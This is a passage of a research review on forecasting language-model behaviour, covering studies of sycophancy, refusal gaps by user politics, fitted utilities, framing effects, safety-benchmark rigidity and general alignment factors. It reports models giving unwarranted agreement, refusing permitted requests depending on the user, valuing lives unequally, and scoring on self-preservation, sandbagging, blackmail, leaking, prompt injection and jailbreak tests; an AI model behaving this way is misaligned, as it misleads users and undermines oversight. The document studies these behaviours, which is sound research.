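In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) instead used invented users, which let them control what each profile contained. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw unwarranted agreement for one of these users, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 points on average. Using another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. A profile therefore had to fit the message to have much effect, unlike the bland bio in Yildirim's test.

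The profile's position also mattered. When the science conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above the rate with no context. A developer can find out where a product inserts its profiles, so they can predict this part of the effect.

### Pressure to agree

Users can also push a model to agree with them during the conversation. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier tests often followed a correct answer with "Are you sure?", and models frequently abandoned the answer. Jain and colleagues also describe work in which models agreed more often when users stated their view at the start than when users objected after the model had answered.

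Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open the user seemed to disagreement, with messages balanced across topics, stakes and persuasive tactics. Without a profile, the models gave unwarranted agreement 34.2% of the time to users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% to those in the middle and 14.0% to those who seemed open. This comparison is less controlled than their comparison of profiles, because the messages at each level make different claims. Each test also used a single final message, so the results don't show how the models respond when someone keeps insisting for ten turns.

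But the effect of openness was fairly steady. After a long conversation that revealed personal details about the user, the three rates were 34.3%, 18.8% and 16.8%. Someone who had measured only the closed users' 34.3% and subtracted the original gap of 20.2 points would have forecast 14.1% for the open users, which is 2.7 points too low but close enough for many purposes.

Training may be a common cause. In three collections of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable response slightly more often than the less agreeable one, though often in cases where agreement was appropriate. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a grader that rewarded either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. For each of 20 values, rewarding the value produced more unwarranted agreement than rewarding its opposite (39.9% on average, compared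 with 36.9%). They had picked values likely to have this effect, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about ordinary training. But the result shows that changing the grader's criteria can change the behaviour.

Anthropic reports a larger change in its own models. After the company produced new training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. A common cause of sycophancy across topics would produce this wider improvement, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

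### Averages that hide large gaps

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone who mainly asks for advice about relationships will therefore encounter sycophancy at almost three times the average rate, even if Claude treats everyone alike.

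Averaging over all requests can hide a difference between users. Suppose users' names make a difference of 2 percentage points when a model writes stories and none elsewhere, and stories make up 3% of requests. The average difference is then 0.06 points, or less than one response in a thousand.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had fictional users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 before asking for something it might refuse. The same political requests came from conservative and liberal users, with these refusal rates:

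| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning request | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning request | 68% | 40% |
| Average, if both are equally common | 56% | 58% |

GPT-3.5's average refusal rates for the two groups of users differ by only 2 points, but the gaps between the groups are 32 points for one kind of request and 28 for the other. About 96% of the variance among the four rates comes from the interaction between user and request. Whether the request matches the user's politics accounts for nearly all of it. GPT-3.5 refused about 42% of requests that matched and 72% of those that didn't, and each rate in the table is within 4 points of the corresponding figure.

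Li and colleagues found signs of the same pattern when users never mentioned politics. GPT-3.5's refusals to fans of an American football team tended to be more like its refusals to conservatives when the team's actual supporters were more conservative (a correlation of 0.42). Refusal rates in real use would differ from those in the study, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not for others.

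### Recurring effects and combinations

Some user effects have the same direction across models but differ in size. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A forecaster who applied the average to GPT-4o Mini would underestimate the effect by 14 points. This variation is compatible with the few-mechanism view, because a developer could measure the effect once in each new model. The view's second premise requires that, within each model, the effect stay the same across topics and settings or change with something measurable.

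The best candidate for such a feature is how well the request fits what the system knows about the user. In Li and colleagues' study, a user's stated politics changed how the system refused political requests but had no significant effect on whether it refused requests for dangerous or illegal information. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a profile had little effect when it belonged to someone else. Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations raised these ratings only when the model could infer the student's politics correctly, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. A developer can estimate fit before release by comparing sample profiles with the requests the product is likely to receive.

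Fit doesn't explain everything, and the exceptions support the second premise of the case-by-case view. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile had almost the same average effect at high and medium stakes, but the effect was larger at high stakes in four models, including GPT-5.2, and smaller in three others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive, so some may be noise.

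Models' reactions to a user's dialect are hard to predict too. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* also tested Nigerian Standard English, which has high prestige in Nigeria, and found that the models' reaction to it reversed depending on the context. A penalty measured for one variety of English in one context would therefore be a poor guide to other varieties and contexts.

Some differences are limited to even narrower combinations of user and prompt. Claude 3 Opus refused certain questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia, on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and Judaism. Eloundou and colleagues found that when a user asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the mix of educational and engineering projects depended on the user's name. The difference disappeared when the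 researchers changed "5" to "some".

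## Differences between tasks and settings

If a model's preferences were stable across tasks, a developer could measure them in one task and use them to predict its choices in others. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argued that large models have coherent preferences, and that these fit a single scale of value more closely as models grow. But preferences can be coherent within one kind of prompt and still change when the task changes.

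### From paired choices to utilities

A utility is a number that expresses how much someone prefers an outcome. To estimate utilities, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

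They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If a third outcome with the same variance lies another 1 below, the language model should choose the first over the third 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked it that question. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but the fitted scale contains only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. A good fit is therefore the kind of economy that the few-mechanism view needs.

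The fit was good for large models. In the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is impressive for a question with many possible answers, but the utilities still failed to predict up to 40% of the answers.

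Some apparent contradictions came from the answer format. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed as option A. But it always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split. Counting it this way made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

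The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when the researchers translated the prompts, added typos, reworded the question, relabelled the options or put the question after a long software-engineering problem. However, that problem was unrelated to the choice, and none of these checks changed the purpose of the choice.

### Exchange rates between outcomes

A ranking shows which outcome a model prefers but not by how much. An exchange rate is how much of one outcome an agent would give up for another. In an example from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit has an exchange rate of two tokens per unit.

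Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between goods by fitting a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to each good, where N is the number of units, and then looking for amounts of two goods with equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, although asking the model directly about any such preference may produce a denial.

These exchange rates can change a lot while the ranking stays the same. Suppose a is 0.2 for two goods. The exchange rate between them is then e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / 0.2. A difference of 0.46 gives a rate of 10, and a difference of 0.60 gives a rate of 20. This shift of 0.14 is small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, about −3 to 3, but it doubles the rate without changing which good the model prefers.

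### One choice in five writing tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested how the purpose of a choice affects what a model chooses. Five models (two Llama models, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog (vlog), and with no stated task, which the researchers call the neutral framing. The prompt named the task before the question and, after the question, told the model to reason within that task. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

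In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were matters of fact, democracy and life expectancy. Five models, six traits and ten pairs of framings gave 300 comparisons between rankings. The two framings produced significantly different choices in 111 of them (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15 such differences at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also ran controls on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of this model's comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing how randomly the model sampled its words.

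Each comparison drew on thousands of choices, so even small differences could be statistically significant. Across framings, the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries changed by only 0.4 positions on the factual traits. On matters of taste it changed by 1.9 positions, which is noticeable in a list of 15.

The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes from six categories, including human lives, money, animals and the AI's own continuation. The overall rankings were similar across framings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs, largely because models put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, whatever they were writing. Rankings within a category were less stable. For outcomes involving human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and between Qwen's two least similar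 framings it was only 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing for a vlog, and for none in the other three framings.

To calculate exchange rates, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. Mazeika and colleagues instead calculated how many lives were equal in value to one other life, but both measures can change between tasks even when the order of outcomes stays the same. For example, if two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1 in one task and 3 and 2 in another, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for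 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The factor of 2.47 overstates the error a forecaster would usually make. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, so noise alone would push it above 1. The typical ratio changed by a factor of 1.55 between any two framings, so someone who measured an exchange rate in a news article and applied it to a school essay would often be off by about half. But for a tenth of the pairs, the ratio varied by a factor of 22 or more. Some of these extremes may come from dividing by a utility close to zero, where a small change in the utility greatly changes the ratio.

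### Emotional stories and imagined lives

A setting also includes text that is irrelevant to the decision. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short stories and 30 images, split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed the stories before 1,367 moral choices, 500 questions about everyday conduct and 250 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

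The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B. In scenarios with a clearly right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing that action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But every kind of story lowered this model's probability of choosing it. Across all models, the average probability was at most a little over 10 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any story, much as adding a bland bio caused most of the drop in Yildirim's tests of personal disclosures.

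Larger models may be less sensitive. For GPT-4.1, the stories made no significant difference to judgements of everyday conduct or to the Reddit verdicts. However, some larger models were more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect in the clear-cut scenarios, but telling them to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help. The images had much weaker effects, and the largest average drop was about 1 point.

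Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, studied personality instead of moral choices. They gave four models a standard questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, each with a maximum score of 60. The models answered it without context and in 12 imagined situations. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The researchers also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for building agents, both running on GPT-4o mini. In all, they collected 39,240 personality records.

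Without a special context, the scores were stable from run to run. An imagined divorce lowered GPT-4o mini's extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6. Imagined places usually lowered its conscientiousness by only about 2 points, but the drop was about 4 to 6 points in the CAMEL framework and nearly 20 in AutoGen for several of the places. Both frameworks used the same model, so a developer who had tested only the model would have badly underestimated the shift in AutoGen.

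The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that divorce lowered two of Claude Sonnet 4's traits by more than 12 points, but they give an average coefficient of 0.071 for the same event, perhaps partly because the average combines rises and falls. The prompts told the models that they themselves had lost a job or gone through a divorce, so the results show how a model portrays someone in that position. They may be a poor guide to how it would treat a user who had just lost a job. The agents also answered a questionnaire rather than using tools to carry out work.

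### Safety questions whose answers reverse

Sometimes a model's behaviour should change with the setting. For example, waiting for a colleague's approval is usually prudent, but not when a process is already encrypting the company's files. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models adapt to such changes. They took 351 multiple-choice questions from a safety benchmark called PacifAIst and added a short update to each that made the previously safe action harmful. They then counted how often a model kept its original answer after the update, using only the questions it had first answered correctly.

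On safety questions, twelve models stuck to their old answers after an update 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on common-sense questions with similar updates. All 12 were more rigid on the safety questions, although the difference was only 0.8 points for Qwen3 32B. Scores on the original questions did not predict rigidity. On questions about allocating scarce resources, every model scored above 90% before the update, but the rate of sticking to the old answer ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3 32B to 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

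Choi and Kwon also analysed 121 failures in which the models had explained their answers. Every model except the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, acknowledged the update every time but kept to the old action, often because it refused that kind of action in any situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as false or manipulative in 14 of its 21 failures, while nine other models did so in only 2 of their 73 failures. Choi and Kwon think this suspicion is misplaced, partly because Claude showed none on the common-sense questions. But a message claiming that an emergency justifies covert action does look like an attempt at manipulation, and Choi and Kwon acknowledge that a model that accepts updates more readily may also be easier to deceive.

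The researchers tested filters that check an agent's proposed actions, not agents with live tools, in 24 scenarios involving servers, data, payments and machinery. Three filters that saw only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful actions, such as logging the problem and waiting while ransomware spread. A filter that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. This was a best case, because the researchers gave that filter the decisive facts. Still, it shows that a forecast based only on an agent's actions can miss harm that depends on the state of the system, which a developer could record.

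### Forecasting the shifts

These shifts are a reason to measure every setting separately only if nothing known beforehand predicts them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, some shifts went the same way in all five models. Compared with their averages across all framings, all five ranked Global South countries higher when writing a vlog and Global North countries higher in the neutral framing. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, all five would agree in a given framing one time in 16. Across five framings, one such agreement would be unremarkable, but two or more would happen only about 3% of the time. This figure is rough because it treats the framings as independent, while the researchers measured each lean against the model's own average.

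The models' overall preferences differed. On matters of taste, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the Global South overall, so the direction of a shift isn't enough to predict a new model's ranking. A developer could measure the new model in one framing and add the average shift seen in other models, though the study didn't test such forecasts. Its results suggest that testing only in the neutral framing isn't enough, because it would show each of these models near the Global North end of its range.

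Choi and Kwon's published figures allow a simple test of this approach. One can predict how often a model sticks to its old answer on the resource questions by taking its rate on the self-preservation questions and adding the average difference between the two sets in the other 11 models. These predictions are off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 18 when using only the other models' average rate on the resource questions. Without Llama 3.1 8B, which was far more rigid than the rest, the errors are 8.5 and 13.8 points.

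One measurement in a different category therefore removes much of the error but not all of it. The forecast was close for Grok 4.20 (21.3%, against an actual rate of 20.2%), but too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (37.1% against 51.3%) and too high for Qwen3 32B (28.3% against 13.7%). Chance explains some of these misses, since each rate is based on roughly 100 questions. The test also covers only two categories of question from one benchmark, so it is much easier than predicting behaviour in a new product.

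Other shifts depend on features that a developer could check. In Shaw and colleagues' study, unpleasant stories generally made models choose worse actions or judge other people more harshly, so the tone of the surrounding text predicts the direction of the effect. In PTCBENCH, the effect of a divorce depended on the personality that the researchers had told GPT-4o mini to adopt. The divorce raised the model's neuroticism score by as much as 6.17 points when they had set neuroticism low, and lowered the score by 2.65 points when they had set it high. This interaction is fairly easy to explain, because the high setting already produced an average score of 55 out of 60, which left little room for an increase.

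Some shifts don't follow such a rule. Writing a Reddit post made Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank debts unusually high among its money outcomes, and a forecaster would not have expected so large a change from the other models' behaviour. AutoGen's fall in conscientiousness is similarly hard to predict, at least until someone finds out which part of the framework causes it.

### Forced choices and real use

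Users rarely ask an assistant whose life it would save, and a test that forces it to choose may make a weak preference look like a strong value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked some countries' lives above others on a four-point scale without one. The study concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

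Counting a repeated "A" as indifference doesn't remove this problem, because a model can lean slightly towards one country in both orders. In the example of the two goods, a utility difference of 0.46 produced an exchange rate of ten to one. If both variances are 1, that difference means the model picks the higher-utility option about 63% of the time. The ten-to-one rate could therefore come from a weak preference that disappears as soon as the model can decline to choose. But a neutral answer may only be what the model learned to say about a sensitive subject, and a slight leaning could still matter in a task with no neutral option.

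A more direct test of fitted utilities is whether they predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the quality of models' work for high-utility and low-utility outcomes. It found no overall difference across 8,400 blind comparisons, and more than half of the comparisons were ties. The outcomes differed by an average of 2.18 on the utility scale, enough that a strong incentive could have shown up. A model may consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder for it.

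The writing tasks in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are closer to ordinary use than a bare "A" or "B", but their results are hard to interpret. A model that picks a country for a vlog may be picking one that suits a vlog. The researchers say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its inference about what the user wants. Someone who only needs to predict the finished script can ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal when using the same choices to predict how an agent would act with no audience to write for.

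The researchers also had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the five framings, and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. For every trait, the models ranked differently depending on the framing. But the scores typically differed from the baseline by only 0.3 percentage points, so a model's rank could change without a reader noticing any difference in its writing.

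## Common factors across models and behaviours

If different behaviours are correlated across models, a developer can test a new model on a few of them and forecast the rest. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical summary of this tendency the general factor, or *g*. Some researchers now report a similar general factor for how well language models behave.

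### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. Researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every behaviour has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If k behaviours all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the total variance is

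(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten behaviours all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance. But it explains 50% even for two behaviours that don't correlate at all, so researchers use parallel analysis to compare the real result with what unrelated behaviours would produce. They run the same calculation on many tables of random numbers, each the size of the real table, and keep a component only if it explains more variance than its counterpart does in 95% of the random tables.

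Factor analysis makes a stronger assumption, that each score is the sum of a part due to a shared factor and a part specific to that behaviour. A loading is the correlation between a behaviour and the factor. If one factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three behaviours, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. In practice, researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that behaviour's variance due to the factor, which averages 65% here. PCA on the same three correlations gives a first component with 76% of the variance, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each behaviour.

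When there are several factors, researchers usually rotate them, recombining them so that each behaviour loads mainly on one. Every rotation reproduces the correlations equally well, so the data can't show which factors are the real causes.

Even when a single factor accounts for the correlations between behaviours, those behaviours need not share a mechanism. Suppose that developers with large safety teams train their models to be honest and, by a separate method, to protect privacy. Honesty and privacy protection will correlate across models, but dropping the honesty training won't make a model worse at protecting privacy. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* repeats a similar, old criticism of research on people, that factor analysis of test scores never produced an explanatory theory of intelligence.

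### A general alignment factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) applied PCA to the scores of 24 models on 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection and sabotage. They assembled 904 scenarios that put a model under pressure, often over several turns. In one, the model criticises a flawed business plan, the user replies that they have experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human score on 50 scenarios that people also rated.

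About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In random tables of this size, the first component would rarely explain more than 14% of the variance, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern. Strategic deception had the highest loading, 0.963, so the component explains 93% of the variance between models on that behaviour.

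Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment and need its own training. The evidence for a conflict is weak, because a loading of −0.113 accounts for about 1% of the variance, and with 24 models any correlation between −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be chance. The direction is also unclear. They take the loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, but if 5 is the best score for this behaviour too, it means they show more.

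Other low loadings may come from scenarios that were too easy. Sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) had a loading of 0.232, but the models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on it, which left little difference between them for any factor to explain.

Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, so they couldn't run the standard checks on whether the sample was adequate, and they acknowledge that the factor might look different with other models. They are somewhat reassured that several indicators agree, including an internal consistency of 0.978. However, these indicators give largely the same information, since the average correlation predicts both the size of the first component and the internal consistency fairly closely. With an average correlation of 0.54, the formula above gives a first component of 55%, and the Spearman-Brown formula for 37 behaviours gives a consistency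 of 0.98.

The 24 models also come from only nine developers. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and the three Mistral models took the bottom three. Petrova and Burden note that the behaviours may correlate because developers apply similar training to many of them at once. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, could also add to the correlation. If it favours a certain tone, a model with that tone will score better on all 37 behaviours.

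Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict behaviours nobody has tested, but they haven't tried it. As a rough estimate, if every pair of behaviours had the average correlation of 0.54, one behaviour would explain 29% of the variance between models on another. The average of five behaviours would explain 46%, and the average of all 36 would explain 53%. Five well-chosen behaviours would therefore be nearly as useful as 36, as the few-mechanism view requires. But even with all 36, a forecaster's typical error would be only 31% smaller than from guessing the other models' average.

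Standardising the columns removes the differences in difficulty between behaviours, which were large. Models averaged 2.56 on privacy protection and 4.60 on accepting correction. A forecaster who knows only that a model is better than most can't say how well it will do on a new behaviour until someone has tested other models on that behaviour to find their average score.

### Safety scores and capability

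The general factor might mostly reflect capability. Petrova and Burden compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of scores on many capability tests, and found a correlation of 0.72 across the 19 models with both scores, which means the two share an estimated 52% of their variance. With so few models, though, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, even assuming the models are independent.

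Researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A strong link between capability and safety might still be useful to a forecaster, because capability is comparatively easy to measure, but the link would have to hold for new models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a link that apparently did not hold for new models.

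The study measured each model's knowledge with MMLU and with GPQA, which is a set of very difficult science questions. It also put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to avoid blackmail and leaking less, with a rank correlation of −0.45. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07, so the pattern in the first group would not have helped predict which models in the second group behaved worst.

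The relationship may not have changed. The correlation over all 40 models was −0.16, and the 95% interval for the shift from the original figure runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Wang and colleagues also planned each stage after seeing earlier results, so they call the analysis exploratory. The original correlation may have been less reliable than it looked.

A second relationship disappeared more clearly when more models were tested. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, while AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. In the first seven models, those that did better at recognising safe records as safe did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. In 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from these 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation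 of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A small group of models can therefore suggest a trade-off or a common factor that isn't present in a larger group.

Results also depend on how a benchmark is scored. Knowledge of the kind MMLU tests correlated at 0.71 with R-Judge scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with scores based on the safe records alone. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may make weak models look safer than they are. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, yet it classified only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

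The strongest link was between AgentHarm and a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests when the user adds a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safety training. After adjustment for knowledge, the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled the developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports a factor for that kind of behaviour, which is much narrower than a factor for safety in general.

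Wang and colleagues also ran a PCA on three safety scores and the two knowledge scores for 18 models. When they used ranks, the first component explained 40.8% of the variance. The first component of a random table of that size can explain about 44%, so they kept no factor.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from Petrova and Burden's result. Petrova and Burden used one format and one grader throughout, and at least seven of their behaviours are ways of manipulating or deceiving users. Wang and colleagues combined tests with different scoring methods, including some where the model acts and one where it only judges. Similar tests usually produce a larger factor. The audit's 18 models and five scores are also too few to detect a weak factor, so it doesn't rule one out.

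### Safety rankings that contradict each other

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Besides AgentHarm, they used two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. These were AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The fourth, ODCV-Bench, tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour for three of the models:

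| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues measured agreement across all four benchmark rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. With four rankings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, so a model's place on one benchmark would not have helped forecast its place on another.

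The disagreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence against a common factor than it seems. Ten of the 11 models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so its results could hardly be used to rank them. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on AgentDojo, whose results are puzzling. Both benchmarks test the same kind of attack, yet every attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on AgentDojo and none did on InjecAgent.

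Li, Fung and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo results to capable models following every instruction, including the attacker's. They note that the models ranked in much the same order in four of the benchmark's simulated workspaces, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. However, the same scoring error in all the workspaces, such as a reversed scale, would leave those correlations intact. Reversing the AgentDojo scores would make Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks and turn the negative correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench positive. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but someone should repeat the test before treating these rankings as contradictory.

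Measuring models' susceptibility to injected instructions in a simulated bank gave a good idea of which models would be more susceptible in a simulated travel agency. A developer who wants to predict how models will rank in a new setting may therefore do better to measure the same behaviour in another setting than to measure a different behaviour.

### Traits in the way agents work

Common factors can also describe an agent's style of work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents carrying out tasks and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. Software counted the kinds of words the agent used, bringing the total to 318 features.

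The researchers then kept only features that were stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks, and differed enough between models. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those also passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature by model and ran separate factor analyses on actions and on language. They found six factors:

| Factor | What a high score means |
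|---|---|
| Planful | The agent states its next step often and returns to planning after checking its work |
| Deliberate | It analyses what it has observed before acting |
| Talkative | It writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | It uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | It narrates its own checking, with remarks such as "great" |
| Absolutist | It uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" |

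Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. More planful models also succeeded somewhat more often (correlation 0.38). The factors correlated only weakly with the models' self-reports on a personality questionnaire. For example, the correlation between the energetic factor and self-reported extraversion was only 0.07. The factor names can mislead, since a model could score high on "responsible" by being polite even while deleting the wrong files.

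The factors are consistent across tasks partly because the researchers had already removed features that didn't carry over between tasks. They also reran the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The two factors for actions, planful and deliberate, came out almost the same every time, so they don't depend on any one kind of task. The absolutist factor changed substantially when the researchers left out software engineering. The reruns don't test whether a model's scores on 11 kinds of task predict what it does on the twelfth.

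For the share of an agent's actions that were planning, the average correlation between models' scores on two kinds of task was 0.52, so scores on one kind would explain about 27% of the differences between models on another. The labels are also not very reliable. When a person independently labelled 56 steps, agreement with the labels a model had given them was only 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

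### Differences between models and changes within a model

Most of the variation in Zhao and colleagues' data was within models. Even among the 79 features they kept, differences between models accounted for only 10% to 49% of the variance after they removed the average effects of the task and of the software around the model, and the rest was between runs of the same model. The factors describe how models differ from each other and do not show how a model's behaviours change together from one run or setting to the next.

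The two patterns can be opposite. Suppose researchers score three imaginary models for honesty and tact in three settings, with honesty as the first number in each pair:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Model Y | (3, 5) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Model Z | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) |

The models' average honesty and tact scores correlate at +1, and a single factor explains all the variance in those averages. Within each model, however, honesty and tact correlate at −1. Pooling all nine pairs gives +0.6, which hides the negative relationship.

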